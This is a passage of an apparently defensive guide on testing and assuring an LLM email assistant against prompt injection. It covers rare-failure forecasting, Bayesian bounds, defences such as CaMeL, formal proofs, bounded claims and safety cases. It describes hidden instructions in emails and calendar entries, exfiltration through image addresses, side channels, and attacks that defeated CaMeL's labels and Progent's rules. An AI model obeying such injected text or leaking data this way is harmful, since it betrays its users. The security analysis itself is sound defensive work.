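The comparison with aircraft is partly encouraging for LLM suppliers. If the assistant takes ten seconds to handle an email, 29,956 tests take three and a half days on one copy and less on several. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that fast computers have made very long tests feasible for other software too, and that the main doubt is now whether the test equipment and the scorer can be trusted. They also say that they never proposed a fixed limit on what testing can show, because the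 limit depends on the system and the evidence. For the email assistant, the limit is probably the difficulty of thinking of 29,956 attacks that differ in more than wording.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but notes that it can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

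### Forecasting failures too rare to count

An LLM's output is partly random, so an email that fails today may succeed tomorrow. A test that sends each email once records only whether it succeeded on that occasion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of each prompt by estimating the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. If the prompts have probabilities p1, p2 and so on, the chance of at least one failure is

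1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pn).

Suppose that 99 emails each succeed 0.01% of the time and one succeeds 20% of the time. The formula gives a 21% chance that at least one succeeds when each is sent once, and nearly all of that chance comes from one email. A test that sends each email once would therefore record no successes 79% of the time. Sending every email 50 times would almost certainly expose the dangerous one.

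Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities in a set of prompts rise fairly regularly as the set grows. They fit a straight line to the ten highest in a small test, using a suitable scale, and extend it to a larger number of prompts. In tests of whether models would reveal how to make dangerous substances, forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes and models, forecasts of the riskiest prompt were that close 72% of the time, and 34% of all forecasts were too low.

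A factor of ten is a wide margin, since the true value could be 10% when the forecast is 1%. But a clean test of 900 prompts would have given no forecast of the worst prompt. The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones and that attackers don't adapt. It is therefore better at predicting what a million ordinary users will run into than what a determined attacker will find.

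Another way to estimate the rate of rare failures is importance sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a model's internal signals so that it misbehaves more often, then correcting for the alteration. Suppose the altered model fails in 100 of 500 runs, and the real model is 2,000 times less likely to write each of the failing outputs. Each failure then counts as 1/2,000, and the estimated failure rate for the real model is 100 ÷ 2,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. Importance sampling can estimate rates of this order with 500 samples, while testing the real model directly would take about 30,000 runs without a failure to support a bound that low.

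The correction works only for failures that the altered model produces. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studied models trained to write more secure code. On one programming task, the altered model never wrote the kind of faulty code that the real model occasionally wrote, and importance sampling put the failure rate at about a seventy-fifth of its true value.

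The paper's own method, ALE, reverses the effect of the safety training and continues in the same direction until the model fails often. It then measures the failure rate and its slope at one point, and extrapolates from them to estimate the real model's failure rate. With about 1,000 scored outputs per measurement, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rates found by direct counting, for rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. One of the worst estimates was about an eighth of the directly counted rate.

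ALE needs the probability of every possible next word from two versions of the model, which developers have but customers usually don't. Reichherzer and colleagues tested it on one small model writing short pieces of code. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) proposes predicting, for each prompt, a minimum number of outputs before the first unsafe one, which could help a supplier decide how often a user may retry. All of these methods apply only to prompts that the tester already has or can generate, so they don't help with prompts that nobody thought of, such as the Polish email.

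### Starting from a prior

The upper bound uses only the test results. A Bayesian calculation also uses a prior, which here is about the success rate rather than whether a weakness exists. A simple way to express such a prior is as a number of imaginary earlier tests. A reader who considers every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After n real tests with s successes, Laplace's rule of succession gives an average estimate of (s + 1)/(n + 2). For 300 emails with no successes, this is 1/302, or 0.33%.

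| Starting belief, as imaginary tests | Average estimate after 300 clean emails | Rate that the reader is 95% sure is not exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 success, 1 failure | 0.33% | 0.99% |
| 3 successes, 97 failures | 0.75% | 1.6% |
| 1 success, 2,700 failures | 0.03% | 0.10% |

The Bayesian answer is easier to use because it is a probability about the rate itself. It can also be used to forecast directly that, with the first prior in the table, an attacker with 100 independent attempts has a 25% chance of succeeding at least once. The earlier figure of 63% assumed a rate at the upper bound, whereas this one averages over all the rates the reader considers possible.

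The last prior in the table gives a bound almost ten times lower than the first does, and the real emails account for only a tenth of the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini give a more extreme example. If we know almost nothing beforehand, a system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again, so a claim of a billion hours requires a billion hours of testing. To claim a million hours after testing for a thousand, we essentially have to believe the claim before the test begins. A supplier with a very low estimate should therefore state its prior and the reasons for it.

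A supplier's past success is usually a weak reason to believe that its next release is secure. If the last five releases all proved secure, and each new release has the same unknown chance of being secure, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 6 in 7 chance. Littlewood and Strigini consider this kind of calculation optimistic because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. For an LLM product, the supplier would also have to know that the earlier releases were secure.

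Kaur uses Bayes' rule to compare two possible rates. A clean run of 300 tests is 4.5 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, so a reader who began with even odds should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 18%. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the same run lowers it only to 46%. The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur's example is a regulator who starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as a needless delay. This regulator would want 915 clean tests to choose between 0.5% and 1%, and 92,097 to choose between 0.005% and 0.01%.

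A skilled team can provide such evidence much more efficiently. If it breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of acceptable ones, a campaign that fails to break a system is nine times as likely when the system is acceptable as when it is weak. That is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts give when the choice is between rates of 0.05% and 0.1%. But if the team also breaks 85% of acceptable systems, the factor falls from nine to 1.5. These are Kaur's illustrative numbers. To get real ones, a supplier has to try the team on systems it already knows to be weak or acceptable.

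Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025), in *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, convert test results into expected financial losses. They built a small LLM application that answered questions from a file of invented names and social security numbers, attacked it with a standard testing tool and estimated the attacks' success rates with Laplace's rule. They then simulated losses 10,000 times, using loss ranges from an industry report on data breaches. The expected loss per attack scenario was $313,712 without controls, $18,966 with access control and $312,256 with a filter on the model's output.

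The ranking of the controls is probably more reliable than the dollar amounts, which depend on assumed losses. With access control, none of 50 attempts to extract personal data succeeded. Laplace's rule gives an estimated success rate of 1/52, or 1.9%, and the expected loss from such leaks in the simulation was $3,157. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is 5.8%, which would raise the expected loss to about $10,800 under the same assumptions about losses. A company deciding how much insurance to buy would want to see both loss estimates.

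Moulton and colleagues simulated access control by making the personal data unavailable to the application. It is unclear why this also stopped all 500 direct prompt injections, none of which should have needed that data. If the application cannot reach the file, it cannot leak the file's contents, so the 1.9% estimate for personal data reflects only that the testers stopped after 50 attempts.

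## Using design and proof to cover every input

An application cannot leak a file that it cannot reach, whatever an attacker writes. The supplier of the email assistant can make the same argument if ordinary code decides which tools the model can use and disables every tool that can send data while the assistant reads mail from outside. An injected instruction may still lead the model to write a command that mails the customer list to a stranger, but no software will carry it out. The argument does not depend on the wording of the email, so it covers emails in any language, gibberish and attacks that nobody has invented yet.

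It does depend on premises about the software. The part that runs the model must not hold a password for the mail server, and no other tool may send anything, including calendar invitations. Data could also leak if the assistant displays its summary as a web page. An injected instruction could make the model include a picture whose address contains customer data, and the user's browser would send that data to the attacker's server when it fetched the picture. A reviewer can check these premises by reading code and settings, which is much easier than testing every email.

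The conclusion also covers only the reading step, when no outside message can make the assistant send anything. A message can still distort the summary, for instance by getting the model to report that a manager has approved an invoice, and it can influence a later step. Suppose the assistant saves its summary, and the next morning the user asks it to answer anything urgent. The assistant reads the saved summary with sending switched on, and if a stranger's instruction survived in the summary, the model may follow it. To extend the guarantee to the second day, the supplier has to treat saved text as outside text wherever it goes.

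### Six patterns and their costs

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) generalize this in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, the design must make it impossible for that text to trigger an action that could do harm. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer a reliable guarantee, so they describe six patterns for more limited agents.

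| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do | What the customer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Pick any action on the list, if the attacker controls the request | The agent can't use what it finds |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change the content of a call, such as the text of a message | The plan can't change in light of what the agent reads |
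| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misclassified | Only answers in the restricted form reach the next step |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while a second reads untrusted text and has no tools | Change a value that the second model extracts | The planning model can't react to the text |
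| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models | Change the data passing through the program | The program must provide for every case in advance |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, such as a database query | The reply can't take account of the original wording |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. Under plan-then-execute, the assistant first fixes its plan, which is to read the calendar and write one email to the boss's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a second email or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the message the boss receives in the user's name. Whether this is acceptable depends on the company. A strange schedule is probably harmless, but a convincing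 request for an urgent payment may not be.

Map-reduce limits what an attacker can do. If an agent has to collect this month's invoices, a separate model can read each file and return only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file wrongly included, but could have done the same by sending a real invoice.

Every pattern rules out some useful work. A user who asks the assistant to "do what Maria's email asks" wants the email's contents to determine the action, which these designs prevent. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, finds that most cannot support tasks where the right action depends on what the agent reads.

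### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) implements the code-then-execute pattern and adds checks on the data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts. Suppose a user tells the email assistant, "Send Maria the report she asked for in her last email."

1. A privileged model receives the user's request, which CaMeL treats as trusted, but no outside text. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch Maria's last email, find the name of the report in it, fetch that file and send it to Maria.
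2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores Maria's email in a variable that the privileged model never reads.
3. The program passes the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and asks for the name of the report. An instruction hidden in the email can change the answer to "salaries.xlsx", but it can't add a step to the program.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it, and keeps track of which values it used to compute others.
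5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tool, the values and their labels against a policy. If the policy is that files may go only to people allowed to read them, and Maria may not read the salary file, the interpreter refuses to send it.

The first three steps protect the choice of actions, and the last two protect the data in them. This protection depends on the policy. If Maria is allowed to read the salary file, the interpreter will send it to her even if the user never meant to.

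Programs can also contain branches, such as "if the email mentions a deadline, add a calendar entry". Untrusted text can influence which branch runs, though it can't create a new one. This matters more for agents that operate a computer screen, because they need many branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents by having the model write the whole plan in advance and adding a redundancy check that aborts the run if it detects an attack. Because the check stops only the attacks it detects, the argument that covers every input probably doesn't extend to the choice of branch.

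### What CaMeL costs and what it excludes

CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. The model read and wrote nearly three times as much text, which raises the running cost.

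Other researchers have since measured a much larger drop in completed tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two models. Turning on the policy checks cut the number of completed runs from 32 of 48 to 18 with one model, and from 34 to 18 with the other. With the checks on, every attack failed in the runs that finished, but the checks also blocked many things the user wanted. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks.

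*MetaPermit* (2026) reports that much of CaMeL's low attack success rate came from runs in which the user's task also failed. The program would run without an error but return, for example, a list of emails instead of an answer. The tests used only one model, MiniMax-M2.7, and did not tailor CaMeL to it, so CaMeL might do better with tailoring or a different model. Both reruns come from researchers with a rival design, who have less reason than CaMeL's developers to get the best out of it. A buyer should therefore ask how many tasks CaMeL completes with the policies and model that the product will use.

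Defences may reduce task completion even more on harder tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that change as the agent works, reports that GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks with each defence tested than with no defence.

The zero also depends on which attacks count. The CaMeL paper excludes injections that only affect text, such as a misleading summary, and cases in which a user tells the agent to follow a document that an attacker has written. Garby and colleagues note that one of the two injections scored as successful in CaMeL's evaluation was of this second kind, a payment made on a document's instructions. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and the benchmark's automatic scorer counted the quotation as a successful attack.

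Another gap is side channels, which carry information through something that the design does not treat as output. Suppose a program fetches a picture from a stranger's server only if the user's bank balance is above £10,000. The request does not contain the balance, but the stranger learns something about it from whether the request arrives. Narisetty and colleagues report that the CaMeL paper demonstrated two working side channels in CaMeL itself, one of which leaked information through error messages or stops that an attacker could trigger.

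Narisetty and colleagues also warn that researchers have tested these designs mainly with fixed sets of attacks. They wrote their own attack on Progent, which checks each tool call against permission rules, to mislead the model that sets those rules. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and their attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. Completed tasks fell from 45% to about 26%. The test used one small model and one style of attack, and Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds such tools, accept that their attack may simply have been weak.

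For a design like CaMeL, the main evidence is the argument about the code, and an adaptive test is most useful for finding a false premise in that argument.

### Gaps that later work found

Garby and colleagues found several false premises by studying CaMeL's interpreter. For example, suppose a secret value determines whether the program runs a line that changes a variable. If the line runs, CaMeL marks the variable as secret. If it doesn't run, the variable keeps its old value and its public label, so an attacker who sees that the variable hasn't changed can infer the secret.

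A second leak is outside the interpreter. When the policy check blocks a program, the privileged model tries again in an ordinary loop with no labels. Whether an attempt was blocked can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and an attacker who can force enough attempts can extract the whole secret.

They responded by building a programming language for agents in which every value carries a label and every operation passes it on. They proved that untrusted data cannot influence trusted results unless the program explicitly declares that data trustworthy. The guarantee excludes what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. The proof-checking program Lean verified the proof. An agent they wrote in this language resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks.

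In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The proof still held, because the program had endorsed the file. Without endorsement the attack failed, but a legitimate payment of the same kind would also fail. Removing the option to endorse data lowered completed runs from 36 to 30 of 48 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another.

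Text can also lose its label when one agent passes it to another, as the email assistant's saved summary could. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no data policies set. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to send a copy to an outside email address.

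The first agent and the coordinator handled the database text as untrusted. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated every request from the coordinator as trusted. The messaging agent's privileged model read the hidden instruction and added the outside email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by separately sending instructions and data between agents, so that data keeps its labels.

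On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with the fix. A supplier could easily have published the 0.2% figure as evidence of a sound design, although the researchers had already shown how to defeat that design. The fix reduced the number of tasks completed, but the reduction was smaller with stronger models.

Nikolaou and colleagues address a different weakness in CaMeL, which checks each tool call only when the program reaches it. Their extension first maps every path the program could take, then checks whole paths against rules such as "the assistant never sends a message before the user approves it". If a path breaks a rule, the software shows it to the model, which can revise the plan before any tool runs. The map allows for any number of loop repetitions, so the check may reject some safe plans, but it won't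 miss an unsafe plan because of how many times a loop repeats.

### Guarantees for changes of a limited size

Some guarantees cover a model or filter rather than the software around it. One is certified robustness, a proof that a system's decision stays the same under every change to an input up to a stated size.

One simple way to certify a filter is to have it check shortened versions of each email as well. Suppose the filter always blocks a certain malicious email, and an attacker adds up to 20 words of nonsense to the end to get it through. The supplier can have the filter check the email as received, then without its last word, its last two words, and so on up to 20. The software blocks the email if the filter flags any of these 21 versions. If the attacker added no more than 20 words, one version must be the original email, which the filter blocks. The supplier therefore knows, without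 testing any endings, that none of up to 20 words will get this email through.

The guarantee only covers additions up to the chosen size, so it doesn't cover an attacker who adds 21 words. A supplier can choose a larger size, but that requires more checks, which cause more false alarms. If each check wrongly blocks 1% of honest emails and the errors are independent, 21 checks block 19%. Because the checked texts are so similar, their errors would probably overlap, so the true figure should be lower. The number of checks also depends on the kind of change the guarantee covers. If the attacker can insert three words anywhere and the result is 103 words long, there are 176,851 ways to remove three words, and each needs a check.

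The number of words changed is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changed. Removing "not" from "do not pay this invoice" reverses the instruction. Translating an attack into Polish changes nearly every word but keeps the meaning. A buyer offered a "certifiably robust" filter should ask what kind of change the guarantee covers, how large that change can be, and how many realistic malicious emails the filter blocks before anyone alters them. The last question matters because the guarantee doesn't help with an email that the filter already lets through unaltered.

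A supplier can also list the permitted changes instead of limiting their size. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) does this for search software that compares texts by turning them into lists of numbers, and the guarantee covers a declared set of rewordings. It is useful only if edits that change a text's meaning change the numbers more than edits that preserve it. In Koomullil's tests, this was true for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short queries written to be difficult.

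### A correct proof and an incorrect model

A proof-carrying certificate is a statement with a proof that a small, trusted program can check. Koomullil uses these certificates for the ordinary computations around an LLM. The aim is computational verification, which shows that an output meets a stated specification, given the inputs. Koomullil does not attempt semantic verification, which would show that the output is true of the world, for example that a diagnosis is correct.

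For the email assistant, a certificate could prove that every recipient of a message is on the company's approved list. The proof would be correct even if the list still included an employee who had left for a competitor, or if another program had added a stranger's address. Koomullil's certificates include the assumptions they depend on, such as that a model has correctly judged whether a document supports a claim. The assumptions could still be false, but a reader can see which ones to check.

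Koomullil also tested certificates for an agent that changed files in an isolated environment. Before each action, software checked a proof that the action met certain conditions. This check blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that the tester injected and none of the legitimate deletions or other destructive changes. The other third of the unsafe actions got through because the conditions did not rule them out. A list of forbidden commands blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. The check fell well short of Koomullil's 95% target, but Koomullil could see from the logs which conditions needed extending.

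Spectre broke the proven confidentiality of the seL4 kernel, a more famous example of this problem. The kernel's developers had written about 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, but Spectre exploits the processor that runs the code. To save time, modern processors predict which way a program will branch and start work on that branch early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the discarded work leaves small differences in how long later operations take. An attacker can measure those differences to work out secret data.

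Spectre measures timing differences that the proof's model of the system left out, so it didn't reveal a mistake in the proof's logic. Böhme explains that a proof guarantees certain properties within its model, provided that its assumptions hold. The developers could add a rule against the kind of branching that Spectre exploits, but Meltdown, another hardware attack, requires a different rule about the processor's short-term memory. Böhme argues that restoring the full guarantee would mean writing down every such rule, including rules for processor features that don't exist yet.

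The proof was still useful because it ruled out every attack that its model covered. A buyer can get similar value from a proof about an LLM system, as long as somebody checks whether the proof's model matches the product.

### Assumptions to verify

A reviewer who receives an argument from design or a proof should check five things:

1. **Policy.** List the harms the buyer cares about and find the rule that prevents each one. For the email assistant, a rule about recipients does nothing about false statements in a message to the right person. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, point out that an agent can still act on the wrong file or for the wrong person if the policy is too coarse to tell the difference. The reviewer should also count how many ordinary tasks the assistant completes with the policy on.

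2. **Labels.** Find out who or what decides that a text is trusted. A user who pastes a stranger's email into a request makes it part of the trusted request. Narisetty and colleagues note that in FIDES, another design of this type, a value counts as trusted if somebody forgets to label it, so missing labels should mean "untrusted". The reviewer can put a marked phrase in an outside email and follow it through summaries, saved notes and other agents to see whether it keeps its label.

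3. **Enforcement code.** Every route to an action must pass through the check. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, extend this to updates, overrides, recovery procedures and anything that can switch the check off. In their model of their own company's protocol, an action normally needs five separately controlled parts of the system, but three are enough if someone replaces a certificate. For the assistant, the reviewer should ask who can change the policy, and whether any other program holds the password for the mail server.

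4. **Side channels.** Ask what an outsider can observe besides the messages the assistant sends. This includes error notices, delays, requests to websites and the number of times the assistant retries a task. A supplier that hasn't examined these should limit its claim to the outputs that its software controls.

5. **User approvals.** Check what the user sees before approving an action. If the model writes the description, an injected instruction can distort it, so ordinary code should display the actual recipient, text and attachments. Ma and Schmid's design ties each approval to one exact request, and the software rejects the action if anything in the request changes afterwards or if someone tries to use the approval twice. This doesn't help if the user approves without reading. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, so the reviewer should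 find out how many approvals a user faces in a day, and include some bad requests in a trial to see how many the user catches.

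## Writing a bounded claim and keeping it current

The supplier of the email assistant now has test results, a record of its settings and a list of attacks that worked, but its product sheet still gives buyers only the word "supported". A bounded claim replaces that word with a statement that includes its limits. The supplier can write one by filling in ten fields.

### The template, filled in

The last column uses the invented test in which four specialists attacked version 4.2, with a few further invented details that the template requires.

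| Field | What to write | Entry for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Every part that could change the result | Assistant 4.2, filter 3.1, model version of 1 August 2026 |
| Configuration | The settings under which the claim holds | Filter on for message bodies and attachments; the assistant can send email without a person's approval and has no other tools |
| Property protected | The harm that should not happen | The assistant sends no message that its user did not request |
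| Attacker and budget | What the attacker knows, sees and can spend | A skilled outsider who has the filter's documentation, sees whether it blocks each email and can send 200 emails per task |
| Evidence | What the testers did and found | Four specialists, 160 hours, 14–18 September 2026. They succeeded in 31 of 50 tasks with the filter off and 9 of 50 with it on |
| Confidence | The measured rate and how much higher the true rate could be | 18% of tasks, with a 95% upper bound of 29% if the tasks are a random sample of those attackers would try |
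| Assumptions | What must be true but the test did not establish | Customers keep the tested settings, and attackers are no more skilled than the testers |
| Known failures | Attacks that worked, and harms or attacks that nobody tested | Nine tasks, one of them on the first email. Nobody tested for misleading summaries or used languages other than English |
| Expiry date | The last day on which anyone may rely on the claim | 18 December 2026 |
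| Events that void the claim | Changes or discoveries that end it sooner | A change to the model, system prompt, tools, permissions or filter; an attack that needs much less skill or effort than the testers' attacks |

The supplier's 300 clean emails are left out of the evidence field because they came from ten templates and nobody ran them with the filter off. They are still useful for a quick check after an update.

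Few buyers will read ten fields on a product sheet, so the supplier also needs a short version: "Filter 3.1 reduces prompt injection but does not prevent it. In September 2026, skilled testers sending up to 200 emails per task made version 4.2 send an unrequested message in 9 of 50 tasks, compared with 31 without the filter. Valid until 18 December 2026." The sales department may object that a competitor with a worse filter will keep writing "supported" and win the contract. That could well happen, but buyers can prevent it by asking every bidder to complete the same template.

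The property is the hardest field to word. If a user asks the assistant to answer Maria's email, Maria's text should influence the reply, so "outside text has no effect on what the assistant sends" would count ordinary work as a failure. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and runtime checks, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if it has no leak that the reference agent lacks. For the assistant, this would mean disclosing nothing to outsiders that it would have kept private if the model had ignored every instruction in incoming mail.

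Dongol uses proof-checking software to prove or refute this property for agents with several kinds of protection, including approvals and spending limits. Testers can't run the reference agent, so they need a cruder substitute such as "a message that the user did not request". This substitute misses some leaks, such as a salary figure that an injected instruction adds to a reply the user asked the agent to send to Maria.

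A claim based on design would have different entries. Suppose ordinary code disabled every sending tool while the assistant read outside mail. The attacker field could then cover anyone who can send an email, with no limit on attempts, and the claim would list the assumptions about the code instead of the percentage.

### Three faulty wordings

The claim "prevents prompt injection" doesn't specify an attacker, harm or version, so a reader will assume it covers all of them. The supplier's own test found nine counterexamples. If the control only sometimes prevents injection, the supplier should write "reduces" and give the figures.

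A claim should describe the search, because "no vulnerabilities found" leaves out how hard anyone looked, even if it is true. The supplier could have used that wording after the 300 emails, although the specialists later succeeded in nine tasks.

"Compliant, therefore secure" joins two claims that need separate evidence. Rotating credentials on schedule, for example, does nothing about prompt injection. The supplier should drop "therefore" and state each claim in its own sentence. The compliance sentence should name the standard, its version and the level. OWASP requires anyone who describes an assessment as based on its supply-chain standard to disclose the level, and the same rule suits other standards that have levels.

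### Assurance cases

The template records the supplier's conclusions but has little room for the reasoning. An assurance case, usually called a safety case in safety engineering, sets out that reasoning as a structured argument from evidence to a claim. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) traces the practice to the nuclear industry in the 1950s and its theory to researchers in the 1990s, who drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal argument. In Britain, new defence, nuclear and rail systems need a safety case before approval.

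An assurance case has a claim, evidence, and an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claim. It can also record defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine the case if true. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) distinguishes doubts about whether a claim is true from doubts about whether the evidence is sound. A reader may also accept the evidence but doubt that the claim follows from it.

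A small case for the email assistant could look like this:

- Claim: filter 3.1 reduces the number of tasks in which a skilled outsider with 200 emails can make assistant 4.2 send an unrequested message.
- Evidence: the testers succeeded in 9 of 50 tasks with the filter on and 31 with it off.
- Argument: the testers, tasks and budget were the same both times, so the filter explains the difference.
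- Doubt about the argument: the testers may have started with the filter on and used what they learned once it was off. The records show that two started with it on and two with it off, which largely answers the doubt.
- Doubt about the evidence: the person who judged the attacks may have missed some successes. The mail server's list of outgoing messages matches the judge's count.
- Doubt about the claim: customers may use other settings. An export of all customers' settings shows that two have exempted PDF attachments. The doubt is justified, so the supplier removes the exemptions and starts checking the settings every night.
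- Another doubt about the claim: the filter may not work on emails in Polish. Nobody has tested this.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains what to do with each doubt about an assurance case. If an investigation refutes the doubt, it can stay in the file as a comment for later readers. If an investigation sustains it, the case's writers must change the argument and perhaps the system, or, if the flaw is insignificant, openly accept it as a residual risk. Until someone investigates the doubt, the part of the case it concerns counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that part.

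The doubt about Polish emails therefore leaves the whole case incomplete. The supplier can't dismiss it as insignificant, because any attacker can use a translation program. The supplier could test the control on Polish emails or limit the claim to English ones. Limiting the claim is honest and takes less work, but the narrower claim would be much less useful to a buyer.

### Confirmation bias and the replies to it

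The supplier wants its case to succeed, so it may look for evidence that the filter works and never think to check Polish. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has made it a central criticism of safety cases.

The best-known bad safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. A Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, and Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his verdict that the safety case "missed the key dangers" and was "essentially a 'paperwork' exercise". The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the accident to illustrate a culture in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe.

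Defenders reply that other methods of approval involve people with the same biases. On a safety engineers' mailing list, Ladkin (2014), in the thread *NYTimes*, asked why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, it doesn't badly affect the engineers who approve civil aviation designs. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message on the same list, reports that companies present the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and that its writer sees no systematic bias in how assessors handle safety cases. This is one person's impression, and even if it is right, equal bias in both systems would not help a buyer.

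Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases, accept that the risk of confirmation bias is a credible objection to them. They also call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor, since it consists largely of interviews and accounts of successful projects. But they add that hardly any safety activity has better evidence, because effects on safety are hard to measure. They would rather ask whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, a question nobody has answered yet.

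Outside reviewers can correct some of the bias, since they have less reason to want the case to succeed. But according to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter kind of assurance case, they usually take part only occasionally, mostly near the end. By then the supplier may have announced a release date. The manifesto recommends searching for doubts throughout, and describes a countercase, an argument that the main claim is false. For the email assistant, one engineer could spend a week trying to show that the filter makes no difference.

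Eliminative argumentation goes further by building the whole case from doubts. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein proposed it in *Eliminative Induction* as a way to judge how much confidence a case deserves. The people building the case list the reasons the claim could be false and try to eliminate each one, so confidence grows as doubts are eliminated. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes asking engineers to argue that the company's system is unsafe, so that their confirmation bias helps them find flaws.

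Eliminating doubts still depends on someone thinking of the right ones. If the supplier lists ten and eliminates nine, it can't claim 90% confidence, because the tenth may be the one that matters and there may be an eleventh that nobody listed. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. A buyer should ask who raised the doubts, and be suspicious if the supplier's own staff raised and refuted all of them.

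That question is easier to answer if the supplier keeps records. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) draw on a review of 46 papers to propose a standard card for each doubt. The card includes who raised the doubt and how, which version it concerns, what risk remains and what should prompt another review. They warn that without such records a company could game an audit and project false confidence. They have tried the cards on two case studies but not yet in user studies, so it is unclear whether the cards help reviewers find more problems.

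### A published case for AI safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary AI company whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The company wants to show that its safeguards keep the added risk below a chosen threshold. Because the attacker is the user, the case concerns jailbreaks rather than prompt injection.

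The company hires people to get harmful requests past the safeguards and records how long this takes them. Suppose a novice using an unprotected model needs 60 answers and gets two a day, so the work takes 30 days. If getting those answers past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the novice needs 70 days to reach the same chance of success. The company then estimates how many novices would persist for 70 days, multiplies the expected number of successful attempts by the damage each would cause, and subtracts the risk that would exist without the model.

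Three claims support the conclusion that the added risk is below the threshold:

1. The model can raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices in one particular way.
2. The safeguards, together with the company's procedures, keep that risk below the threshold.
3. The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the model is in use.

Most of the detail is under the second claim. The company has to show that its tests, if anything, overestimate the danger, so the testers must be more capable than novices and have good reason to try hard. The evidence in the case is that the company chose testers for their skill, pays them large sums for success, and gives them no shares or other reason to want the safeguards to look good.

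Several other claims have only "expert assessment" as evidence, including the claim that the test requests represent what novices would ask. Readers can see where the case depends on judgement, but they would need the experts' reasons to check that judgement. Clymer and colleagues also call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain numbers.

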